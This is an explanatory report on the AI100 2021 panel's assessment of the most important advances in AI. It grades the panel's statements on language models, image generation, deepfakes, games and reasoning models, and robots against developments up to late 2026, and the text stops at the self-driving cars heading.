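# The AI100 2021 Panel's Assessment of the Most Important Advances in AI, and How Its Outlook Held Up

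## The 2021 report and the question it answered

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University programme that convenes a panel of experts about every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, the second report in the series, appeared on 16 September 2021. The 17-member panel, chaired by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, answered a set of questions about the field, including "What are the most important advances in AI?" Their answer records what a group of insiders thought mattered, and what obstacles they saw, about fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and chatbots became a mass product.

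### How AI100 works

The idea came from Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher. In 2008 and 2009, while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he commissioned a one-year study of AI's long-term future. One group of participants looked at the near term, another at more speculative outcomes and a third at law and ethics. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) recalled that the study had raised more questions than a single exercise could settle. He took a proposal for a hundred-year programme to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it that June. The first topic his founding memo lists for future panels is "technical trends and surprises", under which he asked how well the field had predicted its own advances. Reports published at fixed intervals let later readers compare those predictions with what happened.

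A standing committee with rotating membership runs the programme, frames the questions and recruits a new study panel for each report. The panellists are researchers who build AI systems or study how those systems affect people's lives.

*Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* (Grosz, Altman and colleagues, 2015) told the first panel to identify possible advances over the next 15 years, and warned that "surprises are also likely". The panel's 2016 report covered eight areas of life in North American cities, including transport, healthcare and entertainment. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explained that the panel looked back 15 years and projected 15 years ahead for each area. The panel projected, for example, that self-driving transport might "soon be commonplace".

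The second panel received a different assignment. Horvitz had remarked that "it takes at least two points to define a line", so the committee wrote 12 standing questions that every later panel could answer again. It added two workshop questions, which grew out of meetings it had funded in 2019 after reviewing more than 100 proposals. One concerned predictions about people in high-stakes public settings such as criminal justice, and the other concerned the use of AI in caring for the sick and the old. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes the third report, which came out on 10 November 2026 and addresses the same 12 standing questions.

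Littman's panel started work in autumn 2020 and never met in person because of the pandemic. Most members held university posts, and a few worked at companies, including Google, LinkedIn and Sony AI. None listed OpenAI or DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an employer. In Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman described the group as "almost half social scientists and half computer science people". That mix suited the panel's questions, which went well beyond technology to regulation, inequality and public opinion.

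The standing committee wanted the report to give the general public an accurate and accessible picture of AI, help companies decide where to put their resources, help governments plan, and help researchers and their funders set priorities. All of these readers except the public were going to use the report to make decisions, so it matters what its description of AI in 2021 led them to expect.

### The answer to Standing Question 2

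The panel began AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* by saying that almost every standard branch of the field had made major progress in the previous five years. It then discussed nine subjects.

The panel put underlying technologies first. Most of the visible advances relied on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time, over many examples, until the network's output is close to the desired one. The panel listed deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, alongside reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and receives a reward for good results. The panel credited "large-scale data and computing resources" with powering both.

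The 2021 report singled out the generative adversarial network (GAN) for praise. A GAN trains two networks against each other so that both improve. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. One practical use is adding artificial scans to hospitals' image collections, which provides more data for training diagnostic systems.

The panel saw a major leap in AI's handling of language. Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and they can produce text by adding one likely word after another. The panel named ELMo, GPT, mT5 and BERT, and said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on over one trillion words. Several of these models could write news stories, poems and computer code that were "often indistinguishable from human-generated text". They had also exceeded human scores on large question-answering tests, but the panel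 discounted that result because the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the tests and did much worse than people on questions that arise naturally. It listed translation, writing aids and chatbots among the existing uses, and advised looking for tasks where the models' "incomplete mastery still provides value". It also counted the spread of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as part of this progress.

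The panel's answer on the most important advances gives surprisingly little space to the transformer, the design behind most of these models. A transformer is a type of neural network, introduced in 2017, that interprets each word in a passage by weighing it against the words around it. GPT-3, ChatGPT and ChatGPT's successors are all transformers. The answer's discussion of language does not name the design. The word "transformer" appears in the caption to a picture of a stained-glass blue strawberry, which OpenAI's image generator DALL-E made from a written request. The panel did discuss transformers under Standing Question 5, on more general AI, where it called them the usual choice for language work.

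In computer vision, the panel reported that training on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs, was 100 times faster than three years earlier. Surveillance cameras and mobile robots were using real-time object detectors, and face recognition was unlocking phones and office doors. The panel was uneasy about some of this, noting that the creator of YOLO, a widely used detector, had given up the work because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. It also described deepfakes, realistic false images or videos of people, and their use in sexual abuse and identity theft.

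The passage on games lists AI victories over people at the video games StarCraft II and Quake III, at poker, and in a simulated jet-fighter duel sponsored by the US Defense Department. The panel gave the most space to DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human matches. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, worked out its own tactics from scratch, without those records. AlphaZero then used a single network design to learn Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).

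The panel said robots had made consistent progress. Boston Dynamics had built a humanoid, Atlas, that could run and do backflips, and a four-legged robot, Spot, that worked on building sites. The panel pointed out that such machines combined recent learning methods with classical control theory and a great deal of painstaking engineering. Industrial arms with better vision could now pick objects out of a random heap. Delivery robots had appeared on a few campuses, and a group of restaurants in China had opened with a staff of 20 robots, but most kinds of robot were still confined to the laboratory.

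The panel wrote that the hopeful predictions made five years earlier about self-driving cars had failed, mainly because driving in a complicated physical world demands an exceptional level of safety. Driverless vehicles did operate in some places, such as Phoenix, Arizona, where the roads and weather are easy, and an area outside Beijing where remote drivers could take over. AI100's first panel had shared the earlier optimism, which may have made the second panel more cautious about predicting when any advance would arrive.

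The panel was more positive about health care. Commercial tools could identify eye and skin disorders and detect cancers, and some of them rivalled expert pathologists and radiologists. Hospitals had begun to use risk scores, which estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate based on their records. Other software predicted how long an operation would last or transcribed doctors' dictation. Overall use was still low, and the panel expected much of the growth to come from technologies already mature in other industries.

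The answer ends with finance and recommender systems. Lenders were partly automating their decisions, often with consumer data that credit scoring had not used before, and Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund was using deep learning to monitor its outside fund managers. Almost all recommender systems, which choose the news, music and products that people see online, had adopted neural networks. In discussing these systems, the panel focused mostly on fairness, polarisation and the risk that people see only what others like them already read.

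### What the answer implied about the future

Nearly all of this answer covers the years from 2016 to 2021. The panel gave no dates or probabilities for future developments. Its only explicit prediction in the answer was that the uses of AI in medicine would expand. It made bolder statements in response to other questions. It expected AI to take over many mundane and dangerous tasks "in the near future" in its answer to Standing Question 9, on opportunities. It wrote that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end" in its answer to Standing Question 12, on whether to build human ways of thinking into machines.

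Nine statements in the answer to Standing Question 2 nonetheless bear on what came next. Some are explicitly about the future, while others describe the state of AI in 2021 in a way that encourages readers to extrapolate. The table's last column gives a fair reading of what each one implied.

| No. | Subject | The panel's words | Kind | Outlook stated or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language models and understanding | Lack of deep understanding is "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications" | Description | The models will stay unsuited to much sensitive work |
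| 2 | Language models and people | Future uses "could include improving human-AI interactions across diverse languages and situations" | Possibility | People will deal with AI more easily, and in more languages |
| 3 | Data and bias | Current challenges are "quality data for languages used by smaller populations" and how to "remove biases" | Description | These two problems will occupy the field |
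| 4 | Image generation | "GANs are a major breakthrough" | Description | GANs will remain the main way to make images |
| 5 | Deepfakes | "AI automation has substantially lowered the barriers" | Description | Convincing fakes will spread |
| 6 | Robots in general | "the majority of types of robotics systems remain lab-bound" | Description | Robots will enter daily life more slowly than software |
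| 7 | Robots that handle objects | Potential uses run "from tidying up homes to preparing packages for shipping" | Possibility | Grasping varied objects will open up homes and warehouses |
| 8 | Self-driving cars | "more challenging, and more expensive, to solve than had been anticipated" | Description | Full autonomy will come late and cost a lot |
| 9 | Medicine | "we can expect to see uses of AI expand"; risk scores look "exceptionally promising" | Expectation and appraisal | Hospitals will use more AI, and risk scores will improve care |

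There is some reason to treat the 2021 report's description of AI as a forecast. AI100 says that each panel reviews recent progress and also "envisions the potential advances that lie ahead". Horvitz praised the 2021 report for describing "where AI is today and where things are going". Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, took a similar view in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), a talk that ends by reviewing the 2021 panel's predictions.

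The nine statements do not all commit the panel to the same degree. The first could be true of GPT-3 without applying to the models that replaced it. But the word "fundamentally" suggests a limit that further development along the same lines would not remove, and a hospital deciding in 2021 whether to build on a language model could reasonably have read the statement as advice to wait. The third is much weaker. Calling something a current challenge means that nobody has solved it yet, and the idea that it will remain the main difficulty comes largely from the reader. In the fourth, the panel called GANs "a" major breakthrough but did not claim that no better method would follow.

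The report's outlook also cannot be scored the way forecasts usually are, because phrases such as "could include" and "exceptionally promising" give no dates or probabilities. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

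This report has to use four verbal grades instead. A statement is *borne out* if events up to December 2026 match what it said or fairly implied. It is *partly borne out* if one part held and another did not, or if it got the direction right but the extent wrong. It is *overtaken by events* if it was a reasonable account of 2021 but later developments undercut it enough to mislead anyone who kept relying on it. It is *too vague to grade* if almost no course of events could have counted against it.

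There is no "false" grade, because a description that was accurate when the panel wrote it does not become false when the world changes. But the grade "overtaken by events" can sound like an excuse, since it covers both developments that nobody could have foreseen and those for which the evidence was already in print in September 2021. Telling the two apart requires a separate look at what the panel could have known.

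## Language models: what the panel said and what followed

The first three of the nine statements come from the panel's discussion of language. The panel presented ELMo, GPT, BERT and mT5 as models that learn how people use words in context by finding patterns in ordinary text. All four are trained to guess words hidden from a passage, and guessing well requires learning some grammar and many facts. The original text contains the answers, so nobody has to label examples by hand, and developers can use billions of words from the web.

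The models differ in how much of a passage they use. ELMo combines a network that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, so its representation of each word depends on the whole sentence, as *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) explains. For example, "bank" is represented by different strings of numbers in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. BERT, a transformer, also uses the words on both sides. According to *BERT* (2018), GPT uses only the words to the left. This suits it to writing. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) described a Google model that covers 101 languages and learns by filling gaps averaging three tokens (words or pieces of words).

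The panel was right about how fluent the newest models were. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones. But the panel's answer left out the paper's main result, that GPT-3 could take on a new task when a user typed an instruction and a few dozen worked examples, without any further training. Until then, developers had usually fine-tuned a model for each new task, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. GPT-3 could do many different jobs on request, which a general-purpose chatbot must also be able to do.

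The panel also got two numbers wrong. It wrote that the models "consist of billions of tunable parameters", but some had fewer than one billion. ELMo had 93.6 million, according to *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023), and the original GPT had about 100 million. BERT's two versions had 110 million and 340 million. Only the three largest of mT5's five versions had more than a billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, almost 1,900 times as many as ELMo.

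The panel also overstated GPT-3's training data. It wrote "over one trillion words", but Brown and colleagues trained the model on 300 billion tokens. The panel's number may have come from their phrase "nearly a trillion words", which described Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered the archive down to 410 billion tokens and used less than half of those in training. This error does little harm, but the panel's first error hid from readers in 2021 the important fact that language models had grown more than a thousandfold in a little over two years and had kept improving as they grew.

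### High scores and shortcuts

The panel discounted the models' high test scores because of spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to point to the right answer in a particular test but have little to do with the question.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives a clear example from SQuAD, a test of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading model correctly answered Elway. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. It had apparently picked a name near words that resembled those in the question. This shortcut works on most SQuAD paragraphs because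 they usually contain only one such name.

Adding sentences of this kind cut the average score of 16 models from 75 to 36 out of 100. People's scores fell by only about three points when Jia and Liang added a single sentence at random. By 2020, Google's T5, the English-language model on which mT5 was based, scored 96 on the ordinary version of SQuAD, compared with 91 for people. Someone who saw only those last two scores would have concluded that machines read better than people.

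Jia and Liang's models were older than the ones the panel had in mind, but BERT had the same weakness. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a model must identify what an argument takes for granted. BERT got 77% right, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao traced this result entirely to statistical cues in the test's wording. When they rewrote the test so the cues no longer helped, BERT and the other models did no better than chance.

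The panel therefore had good evidence for its doubts, but most of it came from models that developers had fine-tuned for one test. Brown and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples makes this sort of shortcut more likely, and that giving GPT-3 a few examples in the prompt instead reduces the risk. GPT-3 still correctly answered only 30% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test that Google built from real searches, while a fine-tuned version of the much smaller T5 answered 37%.

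### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3 could write well, but it often failed to do what users wanted because OpenAI had trained it to continue text. If someone typed a question, a plausible continuation might be an answer or three more questions of the same kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-step method OpenAI used to address this.

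1. **Example answers.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to requests. The contractors made up most of these requests themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, using about 13,000 requests.
2. **A reward model.** The model then wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give an answer a score that reflects how much people would like it.
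3. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model answered another 31,000 requests. The reward model scored each answer, and the training program adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns rankings into scores with a formula. If it gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. People have to rank only a limited number of answers, and the reward model can then grade as many more as the third step needs.

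OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These judgments came from a small group working mostly in English, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that the method fits a model to the preferences of particular people rather than to human values in general.

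The InstructGPT results also support the panel's distrust of tests. The contractors much preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on large collections of standard language tests. Those tests mostly involve classifying texts and answering questions that have definite answers. In a sample of customers' requests, 46% asked the model to write something, 11% asked it for ideas, and less than 4% asked it to classify something.

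ChatGPT used nearly the same method. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch announcement that it had started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training early that year. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies to train the reward model. In an example from the announcement, both systems were asked about Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit.

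The panel's list of uses already included chatbots and writing aids, but its answer gave readers no reason to expect that so many people would use one. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded OpenAI's figures of 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed a billion active users during 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a weekly total of 1.2 billion that September.

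### Understanding and usefulness

Statement 1 contains two claims. The first is that the models "do not exhibit deep understanding of the texts that they process", and the second is that this fundamentally limits their usefulness in many sensitive applications. The claims need separate tests, because a system could be useful without understanding much, or understand a good deal and still be too erratic to rely on.

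Researchers disagree about the first claim, partly because they mean different things by understanding. Sceptics argue that a system trained on text learns which words go together but lacks the experience of objects and people that gives the words their meaning. They can point to BERT's sharp drop in score on the argument test, and can reasonably suspect that higher scores since then come from subtler shortcuts. Others reply that predicting text about the world very well requires some working model of the world, and that the fair test is how a system handles problems that were not in its training data. It is hard to tell which problems those are when a model has been trained on much of the web. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training.

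Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who sat on the 2021 panel, reviewed the dispute in 2023 with David Krakauer, her colleague at the Santa Fe Institute. They cited a survey of 480 language researchers, who had split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer took a more open position than the panel's flat denial. They still doubted that the models understand as people do, but they suggested that the models may have a different kind of understanding, with its own strengths and weaknesses, and they wanted better ways to study it.

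Events since then have mostly gone against the panel. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a reported formalization of the generalized hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. It also mentions AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The shortcuts that explained BERT's score cannot explain these results, because an open problem has no answer key and no accidental cues in its wording. A sceptic can still say that a system with a proof checker may fail many times before it succeeds, and that someone who understood the subject would need fewer attempts.

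Trick questions have also become a weaker argument for the sceptics. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many containing the kind of distraction that made models fail in 2017. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on it. The makers have since crossed out the claim on their website that people outperformed every model. Nine people is a small sample, but the large gap that Jia and Liang found between people and machines has gone.

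The panel's second claim has held up better. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers then measured how often a model was right every time over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%, and weaker models did far worse.

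A small error rate matters more when a system has to be right many times in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 20 answers in a row right only 54% of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). The 54% figure is the one that matters to a hospital that wants to process records without a person checking each one.

Two features of the test weaken its support for the panel. The researchers built it from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved vision, while the panel was writing about text. Giving models more time to reason helped much more with text than with pictures.

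Some direct evidence on sensitive work comes from medicine. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than colleagues without it. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the clinicians made all the decisions. Still, a model that reduces medical errors is useful in a sensitive application, and a clinic that took the word "fundamentally" literally would not have used it.

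The Nairobi clinics in effect followed the panel's advice to look for tasks that suit an imperfect model. People who ask a chatbot for a first draft do the same, since they can judge the result themselves. Models are still hard to trust where nobody checks their work, so that part of statement 1 held. Its description of what models could come to understand was *overtaken by events*. Overall, the statement is *partly borne out*.

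### Languages and bias

The panel suggested in statement 2 that language models "could" improve how people interact with AI across many languages and situations. The rise of ChatGPT supports the part about situations, because people can now say what they want without knowing a program's commands or supplying worked examples.

When the panel met, there was already good evidence that language models could apply what they learned in one language to others. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 to answer questions using only English examples, then tested it in other languages. The smallest version scored 35 out of 100, compared with 73 when it had examples in the test languages. The largest scored 81, compared with 89, which suggests that larger models carried over most of what they learned in English. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar in InstructGPT, which sometimes followed instructions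 in other languages although its human-written examples were almost all in English.

Models that carry skills over from English still do not perform equally well in every language. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested current models on the same engineering questions in more than one language and found that a model chose the same option 75% to 83% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be random, because the researchers asked each question only once in each language. Persian is also a major language, so the result is weak evidence about small ones. Statement 2 is *borne out*, though the word "could" made it easy to satisfy.

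In statement 3 the panel named two current challenges: finding good data for languages with fewer speakers, and detecting and removing bias. mT5's training collection illustrates the data problem. It held 2,733 billion tokens of English and 0.2 billion of Cebuano, a language with millions of speakers in the Philippines. Xue and colleagues reduced the imbalance by choosing each language with a probability proportional to the size of its collection raised to the power of 0.3. If size is measured in tokens, this cuts the ratio of English to Cebuano from nearly 14,000 to 1 to about 17 to 1. But sampling adds no new text, so the model sees the same few Cebuano pages repeatedly and may memorise them instead of learning the language.

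Developers are still trying to improve language models for under-represented languages. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small model that a team of three trained from scratch, mainly for Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers. The paper offers its methods as a guide for other such languages. The team could not read all the model's replies, so it used another language model to judge them. When that model judged the same 100 replies from an unfinished version twice, it rated 57 usable the first time and 46 the second. Results from such a small model don't show how well the leading ones handle Tamil, but they do show that small teams can struggle both to find data and to measure quality.

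Bias has also persisted. The training that made InstructGPT more truthful and less abusive did not significantly improve its results on two standard tests for stereotypes. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that the panel's two challenges can conflict, because efforts to make a model less offensive can make it worse at handling text from under-represented groups. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors on the company's own test.

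Statement 3 is *borne out*, since both problems have persisted in models newer than those the panel described. It was a safe claim in 2021, and it left out plausible-sounding but wrong answers, which OpenAI put first when it listed ChatGPT's limitations a year later.

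## Images, games, robots, cars and medicine since 2021

Statement 4, that "GANs are a major breakthrough", went out of date faster than anything the panel wrote about language. Diffusion models, a rival kind of image generator, had outperformed GANs on a standard test by the time the report appeared.

### How diffusion models displaced GANs

A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass, and training adjusts it to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The two networks are hard to keep in balance because every improvement in one changes the other's task. The generator may also end up making little besides a few kinds of picture that the discriminator reliably classifies as real.

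A diffusion model is trained by adding random noise to real photographs and having a network predict the noise. Unlike a GAN, it needs no second, competing network. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) gives the training error as ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖², where ε is the noise, x_t is the noisy picture, t indicates how noisy it is, and ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove a little of it at a time until a clean image is left.

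The network's task stays the same throughout training, which makes diffusion models easier to scale up, and they capture more of the variety in their training pictures. Their main drawback is speed. Dhariwal and Nichol, at OpenAI, used 250 steps per picture in many of their experiments, while a GAN needs one. GANs could also trade some variety for sharper pictures, so the researchers found a way for diffusion models to do the same. They trained a second network to recognise objects in noisy pictures and used it to nudge each step towards a chosen label. With this guidance, their models beat the best GANs on ImageNet and matched a leading GAN in as few as 25 steps. The paper came out in May 2021, four months before the panel's report.

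The next obstacle was the computing power that diffusion required. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, published in December 2021, presented a design that needs much less because it runs the diffusion process on a compressed version of the picture. The design also lets a written description guide each step. Stable Diffusion, released to the public in August 2022, used this design and could run on a good home computer. OpenAI had switched to diffusion for DALL-E 2 that April.

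Diffusion now has rivals too. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) called it a foundation for many modern text-to-image systems, but also described newer flow-matching methods that need fewer steps. OpenAI (2025), in an addendum to its safety report on GPT-4o, described the model's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. Developers still often use a GAN-style discriminator when they train the network that compresses the pictures. But a company that had chosen GANs in 2021 as its main way to make images would have had to start again within about a year. Statement 4 was *overtaken by events*.

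### The DALL-E caption

The caption to the blue strawberry picture in AI100's answer says that GAN technology for images and transformer technology for text "can be integrated in various ways". It gives DALL-E's pictures as the example, but DALL-E contained no GAN.

Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues had described the actual design in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* in February 2021. One network compresses each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and can turn the grid back into a picture. A transformer with 12 billion parameters is then trained on 250 million captioned pictures. It treats each caption and its 1,024 picture tokens as one sequence and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Given a new caption, the transformer generates the picture tokens one at a time.

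The paper compares DALL-E with a GAN. Human judges found DALL-E's picture more realistic 90% of the time, although DALL-E had the advantage of generating 512 pictures for each caption, from which another network picked the best match.

Most readers would conclude that DALL-E uses a GAN, although the caption never quite states this. They would also miss the more important point that OpenAI had used the method behind GPT-3 to generate images.

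### Deepfakes

In statement 5 the panel wrote that AI had "substantially lowered the barriers" to faking images and videos. It gave sexual abuse and identity theft as examples, and both have grown. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

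Synthetic video has also become common in politics. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Spending accelerated towards election day. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 ads and $80 million in spending by early September. By 11 October, the project's researchers had found 220 videos and $137 million in spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). More than 70% of the videos did not disclose that they used AI.

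Some of these ads aren't deepfakes and use AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others fabricate an opponent's words. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. The spending totals also don't measure how many voters believed the ads. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads may influence even people who recognise them as AI, and may lead others to stop believing anything. Statement 5 is *borne out*.

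### From self-play to reasoning models

The panel made no forecast about games. The training method it admired in DeepMind's Go programs is closely related to the one used for the reasoning models of 2024 and later, which work through a problem at length before answering.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to explore about 1,600 continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's probabilities alone would suggest. After the game, training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes later searches stronger. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days, then won all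 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and shogi.

Other games required changes to the method. DeepMind's StarCraft II program first imitated human players and then trained against a league of its own past and present versions, because training against a single opponent left it with weaknesses that others could exploit. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so Pluribus, the program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, had to learn a mixture of strategies that would not reveal its cards.

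OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, but kept most of its training method secret. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training such models. Its researchers gave a language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem. A simple program gave each solution a reward of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a further reward for using the required format.

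Training then compared each solution with the others in its group. A solution with reward *r* has an advantage of (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the group. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right and the format reward is the same for all of them. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

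DeepSeek's model improved from 16% to 71% on a 2024 American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. During this stage of training, it learned to write longer arguments and review its own steps without being given worked solutions.

This resembles self-play because the system learns from its own attempts and a fixed rule decides which succeeded. But AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, while DeepSeek's model, like the original AlphaGo, had already learned from human examples, in its case a huge amount of writing. A Go program playing itself also always faces an opponent of its own strength, so its task gets harder as it improves, whereas the developers of a reasoning model must keep finding problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The check is also weaker than in Go, where winning is the whole aim, because a model can reach the right number by a bad argument and many important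 questions have no answer that a program can check.

The two methods have come closest in mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm and learned by trying to prove millions of statements in Lean. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, though it needed up to three days for some problems. AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* had listed among its challenges a gold medal with proofs a computer could check. In July 2025 a Google reasoning model reached the gold-medal score within the contest's time limit, but it wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so human graders had to check them.

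### Robots

The panel's best evidence of progress in robotics was robots that moved well. Besides Atlas and Spot, these included Cassie, a pair of robotic legs built by Agility Robotics and Oregon State University that had learned to walk and run by reinforcement learning. Putting such robots to useful work has taken longer. Boston Dynamics showed a production version of Atlas in January 2026, and Hyundai, which owns the company, planned to use it to sort parts in a Georgia car factory from 2028.

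Cassie's successor, Digit, has arms and is in commercial use. The logistics company GXO began using a small fleet of Digits in a Georgia warehouse in 2024, and by November 2025 they had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates. However, the robots do only one simple task there, in a building laid out for it.

Warehouse and delivery robots have spread much further. Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025. Most of these are wheeled platforms that carry shelves or packages across a flat floor. Delivery robots, which the panel found on a few campuses, have become a modest business. Starship, the largest Western operator, had about 2,700 of them and had made nine million deliveries by October 2025.

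The panel wrote that most *types* of robot "remain lab-bound". The number of robots in use doesn't test this claim, because a million copies of one design are still one type. A fairer test is whether robots entered daily life more slowly than software, and they did. ChatGPT passed a billion users while humanoid robots were still moving crates in a few warehouses. One reason is that language models could learn from text people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hard to grip a cup or how a shirt moves when someone lifts it by the sleeve. Statement 6 is *borne out*.

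Statement 7 was about robots that can pick up varied objects at home or in warehouses. Warehouse robots have progressed roughly as the panel hoped. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robotic arm with a sense of touch that can take items out of crowded fabric bins and put others in. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses and called for human help when it could not handle one.

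Homes are harder for robots than warehouses because no two are alike and people don't rearrange them to suit a machine. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. It planned for remote human operators to guide the robot through chores it had not learned, so buyers were paying partly for human labour. Statement 7 is *partly borne out*, with robots much further along in warehouses than in homes.

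### Self-driving cars

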